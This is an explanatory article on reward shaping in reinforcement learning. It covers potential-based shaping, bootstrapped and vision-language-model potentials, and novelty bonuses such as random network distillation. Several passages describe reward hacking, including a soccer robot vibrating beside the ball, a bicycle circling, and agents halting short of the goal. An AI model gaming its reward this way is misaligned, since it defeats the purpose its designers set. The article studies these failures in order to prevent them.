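# Automatic reward shaping: how AI agents might solve hard tasks without human hints

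## What reward shaping is and why hard tasks seem to need it

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Many tasks produce a score only when the whole task succeeds, so a program that cannot yet succeed has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for partial progress. People have usually decided what counts as progress, but since the 1990s some researchers have tried to have an algorithm decide instead.

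### Reinforcement learning in brief

The learner is called an agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state (such as the position on a game board or a robot's joint angles), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of the rewards it collects. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

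G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A value function, V(s), gives the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of the discount γ with an agent in a corridor of three cells, where reaching the goal at one end gives a reward of 1. If γ is 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value, because the agent ignores everything beyond the next reward. If γ is 1, walking either way from the middle cell is worth the same, since the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later. If γ is 0.9, a step toward the goal is worth 1, 0.9 or 0.81, depending on how far away the goal is, so the agent only has to move toward higher values.

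At the start the agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. One standard rule, temporal difference learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and η sets the size of the correction. The bracket measures the gap between the value the agent expected and its new estimate after taking the step. Each correction carries the effect of a reward back by one state, so after many visits a reward at the goal raises the values of states far from it.

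### Twenty steps and a million attempts

A sparse reward is one that the environment gives only rarely, typically once, when the whole task succeeds. A dense reward arrives at many steps. When rewards are sparse, an agent can finish an attempt without learning anything from it. If every estimate starts at zero and every reward during the attempt is zero, the bracket in the update rule comes to 0 + γ·0 − 0 = 0, so none of the estimates change.

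Suppose a task has 20 steps, an untrained agent passes each step half the time, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of passing all 20 is one in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. At one attempt per second, the agent would wait about twelve days on average for its first success, and it would learn nothing from almost all the attempts before it. Ten more steps would extend the wait to decades.

Small improvements would help the agent a lot if it could detect them. Raising the pass rate per step from 50% to 60% makes success about 38 times as likely, or one in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, the agent succeeds about once in eight attempts. But under the sparse reward, an attempt that fails at step 19 scores the same as one that fails at step 1, so the agent gets no signal that would help it raise its pass rate.

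Researchers distinguish two difficulties. Exploration is the problem of finding the reward at all. The simplest methods have the agent take a random action now and then, so in the 20-step task it has to wait until it happens to complete every step. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a success or a failure. The first successful run contains the 20 completed steps and probably many actions that made no difference, and the agent can't tell them apart from one success.

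If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for each step it passes, half of all attempts earn something at the first step. The agent soon learns that step, then reaches the second on nearly every attempt, learns that one too, and so on. If 50 attempts are enough to learn a step, the whole task takes roughly a thousand. The gain is huge, but it depends on somebody knowing the 20 steps and being able to detect when the agent has passed one.

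### Paying a soccer player to touch the ball

In reward shaping, the designer adds an extra reward F to the task's reward r, so the agent is trained on r + F. In soccer, the obvious reward is for scoring a goal, but a robot that moves at random will hardly ever score. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a two-legged robot to play one against one with a goal weighted at 1,000 and much smaller terms, including 0.05 for speed toward the ball, 0.1 for forward speed, and others that discouraged fouls and gaits that strain the knees. This kind of mixture has worked well for many robots.

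Reward shaping can also fail badly. The best-known case goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues retell it in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Murphy describes the same problem more abstractly, with an agent that touches the ball, "untouches" it and touches it again, switching between two states for as long as the game lasts.

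The agent is right to prefer touches, given its rewards. Suppose a touch gives a reward of 1, a goal gives 10 and ends the match, and γ is 0.99. A touch on every second step, forever, has a return of about 50, while a goal 30 steps away has a return of about 7.4. Raising the goal reward to 70 would be just enough to make the goal the better choice, but if γ were 0.999, the touches would have a return of about 500 and the goal reward would need to be higher than that. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call this sort of rebalancing tricky in practice, in a discussion of a bicycle that rides in circles because its rewards for balancing outweigh the reward for arriving.

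*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) measured the harm from shaping rewards in simulated soccer. A striker that received small rewards for dribbling and for moving to the ball ended up standing on the ball, and averaged 1.7 goals. A second agent was trained with the same rewards but required to reach a minimum average reward. It could not reach that minimum with the small rewards alone, so it had to look for larger ones, and it averaged 74 goals.

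This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It can happen because the objective itself is wrong, but in the soccer case the objective of scoring goals was fine, and the shaping reward caused the hack.

In some environments, very little help is enough to cause the trouble, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025). In the paper's three-state example, the agent starts in a waiting state, where it gets no reward and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1 in 100. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a reward of, say, 100 and sends the agent back to the waiting state. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 99, a little under 1 per step. Staying in the intermediate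 state forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Suppose that, to encourage progress, the designer now adds a reward of 5 in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward at the goal. Staying there earns 5 per step, while the full circuit earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1 per step. An agent that optimizes the new reward perfectly will stay one move short of the goal and get the lowest score that the real task allows. Marklund and colleagues trace this to two features of the task: the agent cannot return to the goal often, and it can easily stay in an intermediate state that is worth reaching but has little real reward of its own. Soccer has something like both, since play restarts after a goal and the robot can keep the ball at its feet. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and they leave a general version to later work.

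Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned against the practice in their 1998 textbook, writing that "the reward signal is not the place to impart to the agent prior knowledge". Ng and colleagues found a safe exception, in which the added reward is the change in a score attached to each state (a potential function). This method still requires a way to choose the score.

### How much people set up by hand

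Rewards are only one part of the help. In a position paper on robot learning, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, argued that the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on many different tasks was what they called environment shaping: all the task-specific choices that engineers make so that an ordinary learning algorithm can cope. Besides the reward, they counted these:

- the action space, for example letting the policy set smoothed target positions for a robot's joints instead of raw motor torques;
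- the observations, where engineers pick and transform a few useful quantities out of everything the simulator records;
- the starting states and goals, as when engineers drop a simulated humanoid from a height to get realistic fallen poses, or begin with slow running speeds and raise them;
- the conditions that end an attempt early, such as a robot's torso sinking too low.

By their account, practitioners mostly left the learning algorithm at its default settings and spent their effort on shaping. To measure how much each piece of shaping mattered, Park and colleagues took three tasks from a widely used simulated-robot benchmark, removed one piece at a time, retrained, and scored every policy in an environment with no shaping.

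| Piece removed | AllegroHand (hand holding an object) | Humanoid | Anymal (four-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| dense reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| shaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| varied goals | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

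With a sparse reward, the hand learned nothing and the humanoid lost less than a third of its score. The humanoid lost almost all of its score without the engineers' choice of actions or observations. Two of the changes made almost no difference to the four-legged robot. Human set-up can also lower the score, since the hand scored far higher with a single goal than in the fully shaped version. Presumably the test used that same goal, so practice on other goals was less useful.

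Park and colleagues also ran Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code and improves it over several rounds, on the four-legged robot. Eureka's reward scored 0.986, compared with 0.973 for the human design. It did about as well when it designed only the observations or only the actions. When it had to design the reward and observations together, the score fell to 0.196, and when it had to design the reward, observations and actions together, the model (GPT-4) produced no working code. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so those scores are out of date, but they still show that a method can look automatic because people have designed the rest of the setup.

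Designers still shape rewards by hand, and in the past year's work on soccer robots they have added more fixes for specific problems. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) rewards ball speed toward the goal but caps the reward at 6.0 so that the agent cannot exploit it with excessively hard kicks. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) rewards a robot for getting closer to the ball and for moving the ball closer to the goal, with a bonus of 10 for scoring. It rewards progress only while the robot is tracking the ball, because a bad position estimate could otherwise count as progress. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) switches between sets of rewards for different skills, since kicking requires speeding the ball up and trapping requires slowing it down. In each case, the designers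 had to think of the problem before they could design the reward to prevent it.

### The proposal

The alternative is automatic unsupervised reward shaping for an arbitrary objective. This phrase comes from an online forum discussion about AI risk, and each word in it needs defining.

"Automatic" means that a procedure produces the intermediate rewards, and no person writes or adjusts them for the task. "Unsupervised" means that the procedure receives no task-specific information except the objective, though it may practice in the environment without limit. This requirement rules out handholding, which is task-specific human help such as milestones, demonstrations, reference solutions, hand-picked events that trigger a reward, and the engineers' choices in the table above. A language model's training text is a borderline case, since it may contain thousands of human-written rewards for similar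 robots, though nobody supplied them for this task.

An "arbitrary objective" is any goal that someone can state in a form the environment can check, so that the agent gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Writing that check may be hard, but Park and colleagues assume the task is already defined. A shaping procedure has to assume this too, because it can help an agent reach the stated objective but cannot correct a wrong one.

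No procedure can find useful intermediate rewards for literally arbitrary tasks. Suppose the 20-step task were a lock with 20 switches that opens for only one setting and gives no sign when a switch is right. Nothing would show which failed attempts came close, so the agent could only try settings one after another. But most tasks people care about have structure. Some states are closer to success than others, and the difference is often visible, as it is between a half-built bridge and an empty riverbank. The narrower proposal is that one generic procedure could find this structure on its own, on any such task, and turn it into intermediate rewards good enough to learn from. An agent with this procedure would need only the goal. It might also find an out-of-the-box solution, a successful strategy that the designers neither specified nor foresaw.

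Nobody has to accept or reject this as a whole. Existing methods each deliver some of it, and four questions help to show how much:

1. Where does the guiding information come from? It has to enter somewhere, whether through the agent's own experience, a search over many training runs, or text that a language model has absorbed.
2. What human help remains? Eureka wrote a reward as good as the human one for a robot whose observations, actions and starting states people had already arranged.
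3. Is the best behavior under the new reward still the best behavior for the task? For the soccer robot that earned its pay by touching the ball, it was not.
4. Can the agent reach solutions nobody planned? Milestones written by people tend to lead toward the solution those people had in mind. A robot that earns rewards for walking like a human may never find a faster gait that no human uses.

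## Shaping rewards an agent derives from its own value estimates

An agent could derive intermediate rewards from its own value function, without anyone writing them by hand. A state with a higher value is presumably closer to success, so the agent could earn a small reward for reaching one. This idea relies on the safe form of reward shaping that Ng and colleagues found in 1999.

### Paying for a change in score

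In the safe form, a move from state s to state s′ earns the change in the potential function Φ, with the new state's score discounted:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball, Φ could be 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the robot gets a shaping reward of 0.99 when it touches the ball. If it loses contact on the next step, it gets −1, which is discounted to −0.99. The two cancel, so the robot gains nothing by repeatedly touching the ball.

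Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures to rewards that lack this form. In one from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. In a simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so repeating them forever earns more than reaching the goal. If Φ instead rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, each step back also subtracts 3. The two steps now total 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

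The same cancellation works for any path. Along the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later score cancels in the same way, so the sum telescopes. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the scores are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. A policy within 1% of the best before shaping trails it by the same absolute amount afterwards. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single moves within a loop can still earn positive rewards, even though the total is fixed.

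Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward cannot be written as a change in some potential, adding it changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a reward may still do no harm in the environment at hand, and many robots have learned well from rewards of this kind. A designer needs the potential form only to guarantee, without knowing anything about the environment, that shaping will keep the best policy. Bahrpeyma describes newer constructions that keep the best policy under extra conditions, for example by subtracting every bonus again before the episode ends. They are mainly used with novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

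### Where episodes end, and scores that change

The cancellation is incomplete when an episode stops after N steps, because the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains and depends on where the agent finished. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it is in almost every application.

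Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode, so the last step removes all the potential the agent has built up. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode, because the agent's actions determine which state it is in then. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that only pass through it.

A second condition matters more for automatic methods. Ng and colleagues assumed that Φ stays fixed during training, but a procedure that learns Φ keeps revising it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the cancellation survives if each score is the one in force when the agent visited the state:

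F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times of the two visits. Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can converge before its potential does, which some researchers had thought impossible. They also ran agents whose potentials changed at random and never converged.

When the potential comes from the agent's own estimates, their guarantee holds, according to Bahrpeyma's analysis, for a larger system that includes the agent's internal state, and it does not automatically carry over to the original task. Stored experience is another complication, since many algorithms learn repeatedly from old moves. If a program updates the score of the arrival state but keeps the old score for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both with the current potential, the reward has the safe form at that moment, but the agent is then learning from a series of slightly different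 rewards, and no theorem covers how well it learns from them.

### A corridor with perfect guidance

Any bounded potential is safe, so the best choice is the one that speeds up learning most. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function V*, which gives the return of the best policy from each state.

In a long corridor with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a cell d steps from the goal has V* = 0.9^(d−1). With Φ = V*, a correct step takes the agent from d to d − 1 and earns

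0.9 × 0.9^(d−2) − 0.9^(d−1) = 0

The final step also earns 0, because the goal reward of 1 and the loss of the last cell's potential of 1 cancel. A wrong step takes the agent from d to d + 1 and earns

0.9 × 0.9^d − 0.9^(d−1) = −0.19 × 0.9^(d−1)

| Steps from the goal | Potential | Correct step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.125 |
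| 10 | 0.387 | 0 | −0.074 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0 | −0.026 |

The agent can now choose the right action by looking only at the reward for that step, without waiting to reach the goal. A 20-step problem becomes 20 one-step problems, which removes the need for credit assignment. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) proved in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that this holds in general. When Φ = V*, the best action in any state has an expected reward of exactly 0, and every other action has a negative one.

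Knowing V* amounts to having solved the task, because anyone who knew it for every state could reach the goal by moving toward higher values. In practice, people approximate V* with what they know. For a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a harder grid, where the agent had to collect four flags in order, they estimated the remaining time from the number of flags already collected. Both potentials required a person who knew the task and where the goal was.

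Zou and colleagues avoided the circularity by training on a family of similar tasks, such as many different mazes, and learning a potential that was a good first guess for all of them. In a new maze, the agent could then use this potential directly or adjust it during training. The method needs no hand-written potential, but it does need related tasks that the agent can already learn to solve, so it would not help with a hard task that has no easier relatives.

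### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first appeared in 2003) showed that the shaping procedure itself contributes little. The proof concerns agents that keep a table of Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, so the highest Q-value in a state estimates that state's value.

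Wiewiora compared two agents that learn from the same experiences. One starts with an ordinary table of Q-values and receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Both agents make identical corrections at every update, because the terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enter the first agent's correction through the reward and the second's through the starting values. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). Since this difference is the same for every action in a state, any rule that compares actions by the differences between their Q-values chooses the same way for both agents.

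Potential-based shaping with a fixed potential is therefore a way of writing the designer's prior knowledge of the task into the table, so it depends on the designer having some. The theorem of Ng and colleagues also looks less surprising, since agents of this kind eventually learn the right values whatever values they start with.

Starting values do affect how long that takes. Wiewiora noted that an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find a goal if the values are too low, but only polynomial time if they are too high and moves have predictable results. When every estimate is too high, trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried yet. A high potential that is the same in every state can therefore make exploration more systematic without any knowledge of the task, although polynomial time can still be very long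 in a large environment.

Wiewiora's result holds only for a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no table of starting values can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes during training, so an agent might still benefit from a potential it learns as it trains.

### Bootstrapped Reward Shaping

In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means updating an estimate with the help of other estimates. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, applied it to the potential. Since nobody has V* in advance, they used the agent's current estimate of it:

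Φ(s) = η × (highest current Q-value in s)

The number η, which they call the shape-scale, sets the strength of the shaping. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and records the state, action, reward and next state.
2. The program computes Φ for both states from the current Q-values.
3. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the recorded reward.
4. It updates the Q-value as usual, with the new reward in place of the old one.

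The new Q-values change the potential, and the cycle repeats. Adding this method to an existing program requires changing one line of code, and a person only has to choose η.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the procedure converges for a table of Q-values when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). In this range, each full round of updates multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most |η| + γ|1 + η|, which is below 1, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. The potential converges to η/(1 + η) times V*, and the actions in each state are ranked correctly.

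The proof covers only a narrow range of η. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit for η is about 0.005, and the final potential would be at most half a percent of V*. The experiments on games worked best with η near 2, about 400 times that limit.

#### What the agent can gain

If every estimate is zero, every potential is zero too, and so is every shaping reward. In the 20-step task with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the agent would still need about a million attempts to succeed once. A neural network starts with small random estimates instead, so its first potential is noise. Bootstrapping does not directly help exploration when the only reward is at the end.

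After the first reward, it can speed things up. For the simple update rule that learns only state values, Adamczyk and colleagues proved that bootstrapping has the same effect as two familiar changes. The bracket in the update rule becomes

r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is the ordinary rule with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and the rewards divided by 1 + η. Dividing all rewards by the same number does not change which policy is best, so the only remaining effect is a higher learning rate. With η = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first success in the corridor brings the last cell 20% of the way to its final value instead of 10%, and the next visit brings the cell before it 4% of the way instead of 1%, exactly as doubling the learning rate would.

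For agents that learn Q-values, Adamczyk and colleagues derived an additional term that lowers the estimates of actions that already look worse than the best one. Next to the goal in the corridor, the correct action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.81. With η = 2, if training converges, these values become 0.333 and 0.143. The gap is still 0.19, but it is now 57% of the higher value instead of 19%. A neural network whose errors are proportional to the values it represents could therefore tell the two actions apart sooner. The term could also entrench an early mistake, because it lowers the estimate of an action that looks bad by accident.

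#### Results in grids and Atari games

In a 7 × 7 grid with sparse rewards and γ = 0.8, a shape-scale about three times the proven limit cut the update rounds needed to converge by roughly 20%. The algorithm had the full map and updated every state at once, so the test measured how quickly the calculation converged and did not involve exploration.

In the main test, Adamczyk and colleagues added bootstrapped shaping to DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network, and trained it for 10 million steps on each of 40 Atari games. They ran five random seeds for each of seven shape-scales from 0 to 10. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level, and the speed-up was clear by about 1.5 million steps. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, five of which improved by more than 100%, and fell in six.

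The per-game counts overstate the benefit of shaping because each comparison used the best of six nonzero shape-scales, chosen after the fact, and with only five seeds some of those scales will have scored best by luck. Even so, shaping lowered the score in six games. A user who doesn't know the right η for a new game would have to run the search or accept a smaller gain.

The theorem does not explain why η = 2 works. It probably works because a neural network changes its estimates only slightly with each update, while the proof covers updates that replace each old estimate completely. Tripling a learning rate of 0.0001, the value used here, is harmless. Adamczyk and colleagues also found, contrary to their expectations, that computing the potential from the newest version of the network worked much better than using the slower-moving copy that DQN keeps for stability. On a pendulum-balancing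 task with continuous actions, shaping also sped up learning over a wide range of η.

Bootstrapped shaping is almost fully automatic, since it takes all its guidance from the agent's own experience and requires no knowledge of the game. But that experience provides guidance only where the agent has already found rewards, so the method mostly helps agents that would have learned anyway.

### Scale and offset

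A good potential can also fail because of the agent's starting Q-values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent in a 25 × 25 grid the ideal potential, Φ = V*, and varied only those values. With starting values of 1 or −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With starting values of 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become stable, because an untried action looked just as good as a correct one. Starting just 0.01 away from zero fixed this.

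The first update explains this. When all Q-values start at the same number Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and Q₀ = −1, that threshold is −0.1. Eight or more steps from the goal, the penalty for a wrong step is less than 0.1, so its estimate rises and the agent repeats it. With Q₀ = 1, the threshold is +0.1, and even correct steps lower the estimate, so the agent has to try every action many times.

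Resetting the starting values is awkward in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shifted the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to Φ in every state except the final ones adds b to the reward for every ordinary step. Choosing b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual reward per step, cancels the mismatch. The shift changes no preferences between states, and in theory it is irrelevant, since the best policy stays the same. In practice it decided the outcome:

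- In a grid where the agent received a nearly perfect distance-based potential and a reward only at the goal, just one choice of b for each starting value led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. It was the one the formula predicts.
- In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step, agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. The formula gives 1, and 1 did best.
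- In Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole and gains 1 point per step, any positive b ruined training, while zero and negative values beat no shaping at all.

As a side effect, the shift rewards the agent for ending an episode in any way, including by timeout. With a cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.95 and starting values of 0, b is 1, and because the final potential is zero, the shift adds a bonus of 20 at the end. Some grid agents therefore learned to return to a cell where an earlier attempt had run out of time. Longer training should eventually correct this, since the best policy is still to reach the goal.

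The scale of the potential Φ also matters. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the starting values are 0, then Φ must stay below 1 for the step into the goal to have a positive shaped reward. At any scale, a step that raises the potential only slightly can get a negative reward, because discounting takes away more than the step adds. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, this happens when the increase is less than about 0.005. Müller and Kudenko reduced this problem by making the potential grow exponentially toward the goal.

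The 1999 theorem guarantees that shaping is safe but does not show that it helps. Bahrpeyma cites some partial results on whether it helps, including a proof that particular shaped rewards make a novelty-based exploration method more efficient, but finds nothing as general as the safety theorem. For an automatic method, a person or an algorithm has to choose the scale and offset for each task.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

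If the agent's own experience has too little information, the potential can take it from somewhere else. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used a vision-language model, which is an AI model that takes both images and text as input. Their method, VLM-PBRS, needs a one-line description of the goal and a camera view of the robot, and works as follows:

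1. The robot explores without guidance, and the program saves images of what happens.
2. The program picks random pairs of images and asks the model which of the two is closer to the goal.
3. A small network learns a score for each image from the answers. The probability that image i beats image j is e^score(i) / (e^score(i) + e^score(j)).
4. The program squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential. The goal reward is 1, so the potential always stays below it. Final states get 0.
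5. It recomputes the shaping rewards for all stored experience with the new potential, the robot trains further, and the cycle repeats with new images.

The tests covered four tasks on a simulated tabletop and three in a cluttered simulated kitchen. Müller and Kudenko chose small, cheap models with 16 billion and 8 billion parameters. To see how reliable the answers were, they took 100 images per task from successful runs and asked the models about every pair in both orders. A model that always named the first image would be right 49.5% of the time.

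| Task | Correct answers | Learning with VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave (kitchen) | 75.3% | faster than with the sparse reward |
| Top burner (kitchen) | 70.2% | faster than with the sparse reward |
| Light switch (kitchen) | 60.4% | faster than with the sparse reward |
| Button press | 59.4% | faster than with the sparse or the human-designed reward |
| Window open | 54.7% | faster than with the sparse reward |
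| Door open | 48.5% | slightly better than with the sparse reward |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | slightly better than with the sparse reward |

Under the sparse reward, runs that reached the goal by luck learned the task quickly, but many runs never reached it. The potential helped runs reach the goal for the first time, which bootstrapped shaping cannot do. Although the answers were more accurate in the kitchen, learning was slower and less reliable there than on the tabletop because the robot had more joints to control.

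Comparing VLM-PBRS with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, tests the theorem directly. RL-VLM-F learns a score from the same kind of answers but uses it as a reward instead of a potential. When the sparse reward was added to make the comparison fair, RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks. On the button, burner and light switch tasks it hindered learning, because wrong answers became permanent incentives. In VLM-PBRS, wrong answers can slow the robot's learning, but they do not change which behavior is optimal.

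Müller and Kudenko tested this further on the door task by replacing the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Having 60% of the answers correct was enough to speed up learning. When most or all of the answers were wrong, the robot at first did worse than with the sparse reward alone but later did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that pursuing any score, even a backwards one, makes the robot explore more widely. If so, part of the gain over the sparse reward does not come from the model's knowledge, and this probably explains the small improvements on the door and drawer tasks, where the model's answers were no better than chance.

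People still did some work for each environment. They rewrote two kitchen goals to say where the light switch was and which burner to use, added a task description to the kitchen prompt, and removed colored markers from the tabletop images. The simulators supplied the observations and actions, as they did for the language-model reward writer in Park and colleagues' tests. The rest of the guidance came from the images and text the models were trained on. Larger models should give better answers, but only for tasks where progress is visible. The lock with 20 switches gives no sign when a switch is set correctly, so photographs of two attempts can't show which came closer.

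## Rewarding novelty: Montezuma's Revenge and other games with rare rewards

Shaping from an agent's own value estimates cannot help until the agent has found a reward. Novelty bonuses can help before then by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Researchers have tested many of these bonuses on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

### A game with almost no feedback

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 platform game in which the player moves through a maze of rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding enemies that kill on contact. The first level has 24 rooms. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) pointed out that rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes.

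An untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random. In many Atari games this soon earns a few points, and the agent can start learning from those. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent usually dies with a score of zero and learns nothing. Burda and colleagues listed six other Atari games that pose a similar problem, including Pitfall! and Venture.

Before 2018, the programs that made significant progress either learned from recordings of expert players or could read the internal state of the emulator, the software that imitates the game console. Without such help, the best programs found about half the rooms.

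A novelty bonus is a kind of intrinsic reward, which the training program computes from the agent's own experience instead of from the task. The agent usually trains on the sum of both:

r = r_task + β × r_intrinsic

The number β sets the weight of the bonus.

### Counting visits

The oldest novelty bonus depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s. With a bonus of 1/√n(s), the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The agent therefore moves away from familiar states without anyone telling it where to go.

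Counting works when there are few states. On a game screen, an enemy two pixels further left makes a different image, so the agent sees almost every image at most once and all of them look equally new. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A model estimates the probability p of seeing an image, then learns from that image and gives a new, higher probability p′. The pseudo-count is

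p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

Suppose there are only four kinds of image, and the model has seen 16 images, including three of kind A. If it adds one to each count before dividing, p is 4/20, or 0.2. After it sees one more A, p′ is 5/21, or about 0.238. The pseudo-count is then 4 and the bonus 0.5. For a kind the model has never seen, the same formula gives a pseudo-count of 1 and a bonus of 1. If the model treats similar images alike, an image the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count.

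Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds. Rewards based on visit counts led to the best exploration when the agent received a compact description of the grid, but did much worse when it received color images, which the program had to compress into codes before counting.

### Random network distillation

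Another way to detect novelty is to train a neural network to predict something and use its error as the bonus. Networks make smaller errors on data like their training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar situation. In many methods, the network predicts the next image from the current image and the agent's action.

Burda and colleagues used a simpler prediction problem, which they called random network distillation (RND). "Distillation" means training one network to copy another:

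1. The program creates a target network with random weights and never trains it. The network turns each game image into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning.
2. The program trains a second network, the predictor, on the images the agent sees, so that it learns to output the same numbers.
3. The bonus for each new image is the squared difference between the two lists.
4. As the agent sees more images of the same kind, the predictor improves on them and the bonus shrinks.

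If the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible image, all bonuses would end. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training the predictor mostly on handwritten zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on the other digit fell only as it saw more examples of that digit.

Burda and colleagues also changed how the agent counts its future rewards. Normally, the count stops at "game over" for both game points and bonuses. An agent that died trying a risky jump toward an unexplored room would then lose all future bonuses, so it would become too cautious. They let the bonuses continue into the next game, since the agent could still find new rooms there. They still stopped counting points at "game over", because otherwise the agent could earn an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Since points and bonuses are counted differently, the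 agent learns a separate value function for each and adds them.

Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Agents rewarded only with the bonus consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. They also scored some points, because an agent has to pick up a key to see what is behind a door. With the score added to the reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Its average score of 8,152 was the first to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the emulator's state.

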